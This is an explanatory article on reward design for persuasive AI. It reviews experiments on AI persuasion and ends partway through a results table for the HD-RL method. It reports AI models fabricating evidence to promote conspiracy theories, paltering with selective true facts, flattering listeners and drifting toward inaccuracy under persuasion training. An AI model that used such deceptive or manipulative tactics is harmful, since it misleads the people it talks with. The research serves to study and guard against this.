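# Rewarding persuasive AI for moving people toward true beliefs

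## Rewarding a position and rewarding the truth

Persuasive AI is artificial intelligence that changes what people believe or do by communicating with them. Its most familiar form is the chatbot, a large language model that can answer objections, supply facts and adapt to each reply. Developers can make such a system more persuasive by training it on its effect on people. They can reward it for moving people toward an assigned position or toward the correct answer. The second approach aims to correct false beliefs. How well it works depends on who supplies the correct answers and what methods the system learns to use to persuade people.

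"Persuasion" has a wide and a narrow sense. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use the wide sense, which covers any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. They divide this into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and lets the person weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Other writers, such as Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, use "persuasion" only for the rational kind. The wide sense suits a discussion of rewards better, because a measured change of mind doesn't show which kind of influence produced it. Akbulut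 and colleagues define manipulation by its process, so a person who ends up with a true belief may still have been manipulated.

### How persuasive these systems are

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people for their view twice. In experiments by the UK government's AI Security Institute, participants rated their agreement with a political stance before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The institute then compared the later ratings with those of a control group to exclude changes that would have happened anyway.

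*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports the most demanding comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated one of ten UK policy stances from 0 to 100 and then discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with either an AI model or a human, without knowing which. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI models beat the debaters by another 4.6 points, and in a later experiment they beat professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

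Much of the models' advantage seems to come from writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and typing speed, the models' lead over the debaters, who had by then practised against the AI, disappeared. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later, though the human persuaders' effect was by then undetectable.

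Little of this has shown up outside experiments. A growing number of campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI to text with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and sees no trace of AI persuasion in the election results. The argument from results is weak because it relies on how far the polls missed, and polls miss for many reasons. The reply rate is better evidence, and suggests that the bottleneck is getting people's attention, as Simon also stresses. The experimenters had paid for their participants' attention. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives the lack of real-world effects more weight than the experiments, and puts AI persuasion, broadly understood, between the median person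 and the median professional.

Getting people's attention is less of an obstacle when they start the conversation themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, and someone who asks a chatbot whether a claim is true is already willing to listen. A reward for true beliefs would matter most in these conversations.

### Two formulas

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the *policy*, by scoring the results of its messages. For any situation, the policy gives the probability of each message the system might send. It produces a message, a listener responds, and a formula turns the response into a number, the *reward*. The training program then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring messages more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many repetitions, whatever raises the reward becomes more common, so nobody has to specify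 how to persuade.

Let b(x) stand for a person's confidence, from 0 to 1, that x is the answer to some question. Someone assigns the system an answer c to argue for. The position-directed reward is the rise in the person's confidence in c:

> position-directed reward = b_after(c) − b_before(c)

The truth-directed reward puts y in place of c, where y is the truth label, the answer on record as correct:

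> truth-directed reward = b_after(y) − b_before(y)

For example, Venus is hotter than Mercury, although Mercury is nearer the Sun. Suppose a person gives this claim a probability of 30% and its denial 70%, and the system must argue that the claim is false. Then c is "not hotter" and y is "hotter". The conversation might lower the person's probability for "hotter" to 10%, or it might backfire and raise it to 60%.

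| Confidence that Venus is hotter | Position-directed reward (for "not hotter") | Truth-directed reward (for "hotter") |
|---|---|---|
| 30% → 10% | 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20 | 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20 |
| 30% → 60% | 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30 | 0.60 − 0.30 = +0.30 |

When there are only two possible answers and the system is assigned the false one, any gain under one reward is an equal loss under the other. The two rewards are the same if the assigned answer is true. With a third answer, a gain under one reward need not be an equal loss under the other. Suppose someone's confidence is 30% in Venus, the true answer, 30% in Mercury and 40% in a tie, and a system arguing for Mercury persuades them to move the whole 40% to Mercury. The system would score +0.40 under the position-directed reward and zero under the truth-directed one, because confidence in Venus has not changed.

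Subtracting the "before" term does not change which message scores best for a given person, because that person's starting confidence is already fixed when the system speaks. The subtraction does make scores comparable between people who start with different levels of confidence, and it keeps the system from being rewarded for listeners who already agreed.

The truth-directed reward in the second formula is a position-directed reward in which the label sets the position, with no separate measure of truthfulness. If the wrong answer is recorded for the Venus question, the right-hand column of the table becomes the same as the middle one, and the system earns its +0.20 for pushing a sceptical person further into error. Neither formula has a term for what the system said, so neither reward depends on how the system persuaded the person. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic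 Belief Tracing*, Moore (2026) similarly criticises persuasion experiments because measurements before and after a dialogue show that a belief moved, but not where or how.

The two rewards differ in which conversations earn them. A position-directed reward gives as much for moving someone one point toward a falsehood as for moving them one point toward a truth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists whether a system can do both equally easily among the gaps in the evidence.

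The truth-directed formula also needs a y, so it applies only to questions with a factual answer. Many questions that people argue about have none. For example, whether a ban on a product reduced injuries has a factual answer, even if nobody has established it yet, but whether a government *should* ban the product does not. The ten policy stances in the June 2026 comparison have no factual answer either, so the results show how far conversation can move people but not whether it moved them toward the truth.

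In the cleanest cases, researchers know the right answer because they built the dataset themselves, but few questions that matter to people have labels this reliable. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the question of whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. The human texts are 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release, and the AI texts are rewrites that the experimenters generated from those posts.

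### With the answer in hand, or without it

A training set-up can give the policy the label or withhold it. The reward formula is the same either way, but the policy learns something different in each case.

If the trainers put the answer y in the prompt, the policy only has to learn to argue for whatever answer it is given, and the accuracy comes entirely from whoever writes the prompt. Even if the policy was trained only on true answers, a later user who supplies a false one may get much the same skill, except to the extent that the skill depends on truths being easier to defend.

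A reward can be position-directed even when the persuader knows the truth. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained one language model, the sender, to persuade a second one, the receiver, whose parameters stayed fixed. The sender's prompt contained the true state of the world and the receiver's prior belief. After reading the sender's message, the receiver chose a stance toward a claim (from seven options in the evaluations, ranging from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support"). The reward was the sender's payoff from that choice minus the payoff expected from the receiver's prior belief. The payoff rose with support for the claim, which made the reward position-directed. This training made even a small model substantially more persuasive.

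A policy without the label is given only the question, so it has to work out an answer and then convince someone of it, and the reward scores both abilities in a single number. Suppose that, on the evidence available to it, the policy gives Venus a 60% chance of being the hotter planet. If it raises the listener's confidence in Venus by an amount d, it gains d when Venus is right and loses d when Venus is wrong, for an expected reward of 0.6d − 0.4d = 0.2d. This grows with d, so simple subtraction rewards the policy most for pushing the listener all the way to certainty, even though the evidence supports only 60%. The same holds for any probability above one half. A developer who wants calibrated listeners needs a different formula, such as one that penalises the square of the listener's remaining error, which has its highest expected value when the listener also ends at 60%.

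One way to avoid mixing abilities is to score correctness separately. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) does this for a model that has to pick the correct image and explain its reasoning. A second, frozen model, the listener, reads the reasoning with the final answer removed and gives a probability for the correct image. The reward adds three parts: one point for correct formatting, half a point if the reasoner's own answer is right, and half the amount by which the listener's probability exceeds 0.5. The last part can never exceed a quarter of a point, so a correct answer always counts for at least twice as much as a convincing explanation. The method was meant to address the familiar problem of explanations that read fluently but are wrong. However, the listener is a model, and people may find different things convincing.

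### True statements, true beliefs and approval

People discussing "truthful" AI tend to conflate three goals: that the system makes true statements, that the listener ends up with true beliefs, and that the listener approves of the answer. A system can achieve any one of these without the others.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue for holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness (what the system says is true) rather than honesty (it says only what it believes). They would judge a system by its statements and not by their effects, because establishing whether a falsehood did damage means tracing causes well beyond the conversation, which is difficult and expensive. Rewarding a system for moving people toward true beliefs involves some of that work, since someone has to find out what the listener believed before and after the conversation, which isn't needed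 to check statements.

True statements can produce false beliefs. A system could tell someone that Mercury is much closer to the Sun than Venus, that it receives more than three times as much sunlight per square metre, and that the clouds of Venus reflect most of the light that reaches them. These statements are all correct, but a person who hears only them could easily drop from 30% to 10% on the claim that Venus is hotter, because the system has left out the thick carbon dioxide atmosphere that traps the heat. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. The theory behind Cheng and You's experiments describes a similar strategy, in which a sender gains by choosing what to reveal, without lying, and partial disclosure often persuades better than full disclosure.

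Conversely, an invented survey in which 99% of astronomers pick Venus might raise the same person's confidence in that answer from 30% to 60%. A standard for statements would fail the system for inventing the survey, but the truth-directed reward would give it +0.30.

Approval is the easiest of the three to collect, because users supply it through ratings, clicks and return visits, but it is also the least tied to truth. A person convinced that Mercury is hotter than Venus may well prefer a chatbot that agrees. Researchers call this fault in a chatbot sycophancy. Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that training on clicks could produce falsehoods optimised to attract clicks, perhaps without the developers knowing.

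In the June 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the persuaders' factual claims through an automated fact-checker and compared the results with listeners' reports. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate claims were. Mistakes by the fact-checker would weaken the measured correlation, so the true one may be somewhat higher. Even so, training a system on these listeners' impressions would barely reward it for getting its facts right.

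## What persuasion training does to accuracy, and whether truth persuades better

A truth-directed reward needs a correct answer for every training question, and correct answers can be hard or impossible to get. A developer might be able to do without them if people were much easier to move toward truths than toward falsehoods, because training a system purely to persuade would then also make it more accurate.

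Whether this hope is reasonable depends on the *truth advantage*, the extent to which a persuader moves people more when arguing for true claims than for false ones:

> truth advantage = average belief shift when arguing for the true answer − average belief shift when arguing for a false answer

Any persuasive advantage that truth has can affect training only through the system's choices. A system assigned a position still chooses its statements, so it would become more accurate if accurate statements persuaded better than inaccurate ones. A system free to pick its side would also become more accurate if true positions were easier to argue for. But a system assigned a false position can't switch sides, and it is rewarded for moving people toward that position even if the true one would have been much easier to argue for.

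A similar hope motivates debate, a proposal for supervising AI in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, its core premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

### Training for persuasion and the accuracy of claims

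The largest body of evidence on how persuasion training affects a system's statements comes from the AI Security Institute's experiments with 19 language models. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports on conversations between these models and 76,977 UK adults about 707 political stances. The models argued for assigned stances, and the researchers checked 466,769 of their factual claims.

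The researchers paired some of the models with a *reward model*, which scores possible replies. To build it, they took 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how the participant's opinion had moved, and trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation so far. In later conversations, the persuading model drafted 12 replies at every turn in one study and 20 in the next, according to the preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). The participant saw only the reply with the highest predicted effect.

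This procedure doesn't change the persuading model, so it is milder than reinforcement learning, which could push a model further, even into fabrication. But the score used to pick the reply is effectively a position-directed reward, because it is higher when a reply is predicted to move people further toward the assigned stance.

Picking replies this way added 2.3 percentage points to an average effect of 7.3 for two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The smaller Llama became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on an average of 9.8, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the reward model's choice to matter much. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive past conversations produced no measurable gain.

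The replies that scored well contained more facts. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's own moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

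One might expect a system that persuades with facts to be under pressure to get them right. Overall the models did fairly well, with 81% of their claims rated more accurate than not. But the set-ups that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the reply (Llama 3.1) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
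| Training on persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1) | no clear effect | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The instruction to use facts similarly reduced the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and, in one of the studies, from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5. The first row of the table is the cleanest evidence about training for persuasion, and it shows a small loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell much more between the two versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not disclosed everything it changed between them, so we can't attribute that drop to training for persuasion.

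These figures could mean that false claims persuade better, or that they accompany something else that persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for the second explanation. When they told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but it persuaded no better. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. Listeners seem to respond to the number of apparent facts, and a model that has to produce many of them gets more wrong, plausibly because it runs out of well-documented facts on the topic and turns to more obscure ones.

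The researchers estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would move people 15.9 points and make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average set-up made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The combined system would therefore make roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five. Listeners would have little to help them tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

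If inaccuracy is only a by-product, a developer should be able to penalise false claims without losing much persuasive power. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments can't show whether penalising false claims would lead people to true conclusions, because political stances aren't labelled true or false.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In four experiments from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated their theory above 25 and below 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) could continue. Each then talked with a model instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the model arguing against a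 theory was nearly always on the side of the truth.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed by further training, and the second used the standard version. The third used the standard version with instructions to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four of the strongest models available at the time. The instructions in every experiment except the third explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence.

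| Model | Belief shift when arguing for the theory | Belief shift when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

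In the first two experiments, arguing for the theories and arguing against them shifted belief by amounts too similar to distinguish from chance differences. Claude and Grok moved people somewhat further toward the theories than away from them, and Gemini did the reverse. So when the models were free to lie, Costello and colleagues found that arguing for the truth did not consistently shift average belief more than arguing against it. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. One participant's rating of the claim that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

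In the first experiment, participants also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger than those of the model arguing against the theory (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale). They said the misleading model gave them more new information, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. This may be because everyone had picked a theory they found partly believable, so a model arguing against it was contradicting them. A reward based on these ratings would have favoured the misleading conversations.

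More people made large shifts toward the truth than away from it, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The fourth experiment found the same pattern. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. The scale may account for part of the gap, because people started at 55 on average. Anyone who started at 40 or higher could fall by 40 points, but only those who started at 60 or lower could rise by that much.

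False beliefs induced in this way were also easy to reverse. After hearing the case for a theory, participants learned that the model had probably misled them, and a fresh model with the full transcript rebutted the first model's false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant worried about chemtrails ended at 10. Outside an experiment, though, few misled people will get an immediate correction from a system that has read the whole conversation.

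### Telling the model to be accurate

The third experiment shows how truth can have an advantage even when listeners don't find true claims more persuasive. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut its effect when arguing for the theories by about two thirds, but left its effect when arguing against them about the same. Costello and colleagues did not preregister this experiment separately and treat its results as exploratory, but the difference was large.

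In 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, which explains some of the reduction in the model's effect. When the model did argue for the theory, the instruction still reduced its effect to 64% of what standard GPT-4o achieved without the instruction.

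The remaining effect came largely from paltering, such as stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or putting two true claims together to imply a false conclusion. Most of what the models said in favour of the theories was accurate even in the first two experiments. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, Costello and colleagues found that the models still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Penalising false claims would remove some of a model's ability to mislead, but checking statements individually would miss a misleading selection of true ones.

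GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved as though it already had such an instruction. Like the others, it was allowed to invent evidence, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, compared with 88% to 97% for Claude, Gemini and Grok. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of them, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. Among people assigned to hear it argue for a theory, belief in that theory fell 14 points. All four models faced listeners recruited in the same way, so the difference came from how the developers had built them.

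### What people are willing to repeat

In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory cut the proportion who would publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points, and raised the proportion who would publish one opposing it by 22.2 points. Hearing the case for the theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok increased supportive posting by 8.8 and 8.5 points, both just short of statistical significance, and Gemini had no detectable effect.

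This gap appeared even among people whose own beliefs had not moved in the direction the model argued for. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share publicly because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Nobody published anything, so the evidence concerns only intentions. If the finding holds up, truth has an advantage in what people say publicly that it lacks in what they privately believe. A reward based on changes in private belief would not capture that advantage.

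### When listeners can tell the difference

People who choose a theory because they are unsure about it may have trouble noticing bad arguments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied how sure people were and used questions with known answers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and gave their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. The questions were hard, and a separate group of students got only 47% right.

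Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. On the fifth question the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched to the adviser's answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

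The table compares advisers that had been right in all four earlier conversations with advisers that had been wrong in all four. "Feedback" means participants learned the correct answer after every conversation.

| Participants on the last question | Switched after a reliable adviser | Switched after an unreliable adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, without feedback | 90% | 89% |
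| Confident and right, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Participants' trust in the adviser started high. With feedback, they learned to discount an adviser that was repeatedly wrong, though not completely. Without feedback, four wrong answers out of four made no detectable difference to their trust. The apparent preference for the unreliable adviser in the last row was not statistically significant.

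These results bear on another way of leaving truth out of the reward, which is to rely on users to abandon systems that mislead them. Users can do this only if they find out who was right. As Jones and colleagues point out, people mostly ask AI about things they don't already know, and many historical, interpersonal and political questions are never settled. Developers would also struggle to find truth labels for those questions, so users' experience would be least useful as a substitute for labels where developers need one most.

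### The truth advantage grows with confidence

In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 was no better at persuading people of true answers than of false ones on the last question. It succeeded 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, a difference that could easily be chance. True answers had no advantage on the last question in the second experiment either. In both experiments, the last question was one the participant had been unsure about. On the first question, when people were confident and the adviser had no track record, the same model succeeded 84% of the time with true answers and 57% with false ones.

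To test whether confidence explained the difference, Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations from all four experiments, using the 677 in which a model disagreed with the participant. The models succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. This gap grew with the participant's confidence, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%. Nearly all of the growth came from people who had been right to begin with. Over that range, the predicted chance of a model talking them out of the right answer fell from 82% to 60%, while the chance of it correcting people who had been wrong fell only from 83% to 77%.

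This suggests that the advantage comes from what the listener already knows. Someone who understands why an answer is right can spot flaws in opposing arguments that someone guessing would miss. The advantage appeared only when the adviser had to explain and defend its position. In the third experiment, people who saw only a message stating the answer, with no argument, were no more likely to adopt a true answer than a false one (25% and 32%).

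Some of the truth advantage may come from models conceding when they are assigned to argue for a falsehood. They conceded in 8% of those conversations, and in only one of the 1,467 where they argued for the truth. Nearly half of the concessions came from one question, about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and models assigned to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time. Without the conversations that ended in a concession, the overall truth advantage shrank a little and fell just short of statistical significance, though its link with confidence became stronger. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. If newer models argue for falsehoods without conceding, this part of the truth advantage will disappear.

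### Human persuaders and flattery

Arguing for the truth gave human advisers a clearer advantage than it gave the models. In the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded participants on the last question 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. For GPT-5, the rates were 78% and 63%. That gap fell just short of statistical significance, and the experiment did not establish that the human and AI gaps differed. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time.

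GPT-5 also gained more than human advisers did from a good record. It succeeded 90% of the time after four right answers and 55% after two right and two wrong, while the human advisers' record made no clear difference. Jones and colleagues suggest that the advisers often lacked the knowledge to explain even a correct answer well. When arguing for true answers, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, including one adviser's claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5 made false statements in about 5%.

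In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while chatting with a persuader who steered them toward either correct or incorrect answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won more agreement than human persuaders in both directions, even though the humans could earn bonuses for succeeding. It therefore raised quiz takers' scores more than the humans did when it argued for correct answers, and lowered them more when it argued for incorrect ones.

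Jones and colleagues also labelled 3,563 conversations for features such as mathematical arguments, appeals to authority and false statements, to see which were associated with successful persuasion. Flattery had the strongest association. After adjusting for the other features, the odds of success were 1.8 times as high in conversations where the model flattered the participant. Misleading statements were the only other feature that still predicted success after adjustment. Because a model may flatter someone who is already coming to agree, the researchers also examined its opening message alone, and found that the odds of success were 2.5 times as high when that message contained flattery. Only an experiment that assigned flattery at random could show that it causes people to agree. If it does, flattery could also earn a model reward in training meant to move people toward true beliefs.

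### Arguing for what a model already holds

Carro and colleagues compared how well models argue for positions they already hold and for positions they don't. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and contested opinions, repeating and rewording each question to find the stance each model took consistently. This left 145 questions. The models then debated these questions in pairs, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four won more often when they argued for the stance they had already taken.

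The result can't measure a truth advantage because these questions have no right answers, even though it looks like support for the idea that lying is harder. It may not measure skill in arguing either. The judge picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing for it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior views mattered a good deal. If the debaters and the judge tend to lean the same way, a debater will win more often when defending its own stance, even if it argues that side no better than the other.

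A further test fits this explanation. A different model, GPT-5, compared arguments without knowing the writer's initial stance, and it rated the arguments against that stance as clearer and more relevant. Jones and colleagues' human advisers persuaded people about as often when arguing for the answer they had first given (50% of the time) as when arguing against it (48%).

### Why the results differ

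Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in who took part. Costello and colleagues admitted only people who were unsure about the theory they discussed, and found no consistent advantage for truth in average belief. Jones and colleagues found almost no advantage among unsure people but a substantial one among confident people who were right. Both results fit the view that people use what they already know to resist falsehoods. The two teams measured confidence differently and asked about very different subjects, so the match is suggestive rather than exact.

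Truth also did better in three cases because something restricted the persuader. Human advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiment struggled to defend false answers. GPT-4o, when instructed to be accurate, had less material for a conspiracy theory than against it, and GPT-5.2 mostly declined to argue for one. Training for persuasion alone would tend to remove such restrictions, because conceding a point or refusing an assignment earns no reward.

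The answer also depends on the measure. In Costello and colleagues' work, the same conversations gave three different results when measured by average belief, very large shifts and willingness to post. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the accuracy of statements, which can fall even when nobody can label the conclusion true or false.

Even the advantage among confident listeners would not make a reward for persuasion favour the truth. Take a system that may choose its own side and earns the rise in the listener's confidence in whichever answer it argues for. In Jones and colleagues' scale, zero confidence means a coin toss, so someone who is 90% confident in the right answer gives it a probability of about 0.95. Arguing for the truth can raise that by 0.05 at most. Arguing for the falsehood has a 60% chance of making the person switch, which means lifting the false answer from 0.05 to at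 least 0.50, a gain of 0.45 or more. In the other 40% of cases the system loses at most 0.05. The expected reward is then at least:

> 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.25

The system would get at least five times as much reward for talking this person out of the right answer as for confirming it, even though truth has its greatest advantage with this kind of listener. A truth-directed reward still gives at most +0.05 for confirming the answer, but it penalizes successful deception.

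## Training a system on whether people end up right

HD-RL is a training method that rewards a language model when people who read its explanations make correct decisions. Dong Shu, Ziyang Guo and colleagues introduced it in October 2026 in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, where readers try to tell AI-written Reddit posts from human ones. The reward is truth-directed because it rises as readers become more likely to give the recorded answer. Training requires reactions to tens of thousands of new explanations, more than volunteers could easily supply, so the researchers fitted a human decision simulator to real people's choices and computed the reward from its predictions.

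### Collecting real decisions

The model in training gives readers two to six hints about a post instead of a verdict. Each hint begins with "Look for" and might point to informal punctuation or neatly balanced sentences. Shu and colleagues chose this format so that readers would return to the post instead of adopting the system's answer, though the wording of a hint can still suggest an answer.

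The researchers had 4,520 posts, half human and half AI. They used 60% to learn how readers respond to hints, 25% to train the policy and 15% for the final test. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 each wrote a set of hints for each post in the first group, and the researchers kept the two sets that differed most. Visitors to a public research website then read a post with one set of hints, answered "human" or "AI", and learned whether they were right. Over four months, 2,452 unpaid volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 posts, or about four decisions for each pairing of a post with a set of hints.

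The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI posts, which means they answered "human" about 60% of the time for both kinds.

### Predicting what readers will choose

The simulator takes a post and its hints and estimates the probability that a reader will answer "AI". It runs both through Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and takes the 5,120 numbers that the model's last layer produces. Five small neural networks, trained on the volunteers' decisions, each turn these numbers into a probability, and the simulator averages the results. Qwen stays fixed because a large model could memorise 21,000 decisions.

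The simulator was 71.0% accurate on posts it had not trained on. Because readers disagree, Shu and colleagues put the highest possible accuracy at 72.9%, the score for always predicting the majority answer to each pairing of post and hints. Without the hints, accuracy fell to 60.8%. This drop matters because training compares different hints for the same post, and a simulator that ignored the hints would give them all the same score.

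The 72.9% ceiling is too high because the researchers took each majority from the same four or so decisions that they then scored it against. Even if every reader had tossed a coin, the majority would match 69% of those decisions on average. If two readers in three gave the more common answer to each pairing, this method would produce a ceiling of about 72.9%, but nobody could predict more than about 67% of new decisions. The simulator should therefore not be able to reach 71.0%, so the 71.0% and 72.9% probably measure different things. The researchers may have scored the simulator on a single answer per pairing, as their formula for its accuracy suggests. A better test is whether the hints it rates highest help real people.

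### The reward

During training, the policy, which also starts as Qwen 3.6, sees a post without its label and writes eight sets of hints. For each set, the simulator supplies q, the predicted chance that a reader will choose correctly. The reward uses the natural logarithm of q:

> r = max(1 + log q, −5)

| Predicted chance of a correct decision (q) | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 − 2.303 | −1.30 |
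| 0.5 | 1 − 0.693 | +0.31 |
| 0.9 | 1 − 0.105 | +0.89 |

Raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 1.61 to the reward, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.59. The policy therefore gains most by fixing hints that mislead nearly everyone, but the reward's steepness at low q can also do harm when a label is wrong. The floor of −5 applies only when q falls below about 0.25% and limits the influence of extreme predictions.

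Like a penalty on squared error, the logarithm discourages the policy from pushing readers further than the evidence supports. If there is a 60% chance that AI wrote a post, and the hints lead a share s of readers to answer "AI", the expected reward is:

> 1 + 0.6 log s + 0.4 log(1 − s)

This is highest at s = 0.6, so the best hints leave readers divided in proportion to the evidence. That division lowers accuracy, because on average 52% of readers would be right (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if they all followed the stronger evidence. Shu and colleagues judged their method by accuracy but left a comparison with a reward of q alone to future work.

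Training subtracts two penalties from the reward. The first is 0.04 times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. This penalty discourages the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well with the simulator. The second is 0.001 for each token (a word or part of a word). A set of hints that runs 100 tokens longer loses 0.1, so it has to raise q from 0.60 to about 0.66 to make up for the penalty.

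The training program then compares each set of hints with the other seven for the same post. It subtracts the group's average reward from the set's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a set counts as good only if it earns more than the average. This avoids penalizing the policy for posts that would confuse readers whatever hints they saw.

### The test on new readers

For the final test, Shu and colleagues randomly assigned 693 people from the same website's audience to receive hints from one of four policies. These readers made 7,455 decisions about 678 new posts. All four policies started as Qwen 3.6 but were trained with different rewards. The table shows readers' estimated accuracy, adjusted for differences between posts, readers and amounts of practice, with 95% confidence intervals.

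| Policy | What training rewarded | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD-RL | Correct decisions, as predicted from real people's choices | 63.7% (60.4–66.8) | 66.6% (62.8–70.1) | 60.7% (56.6–64.6) |
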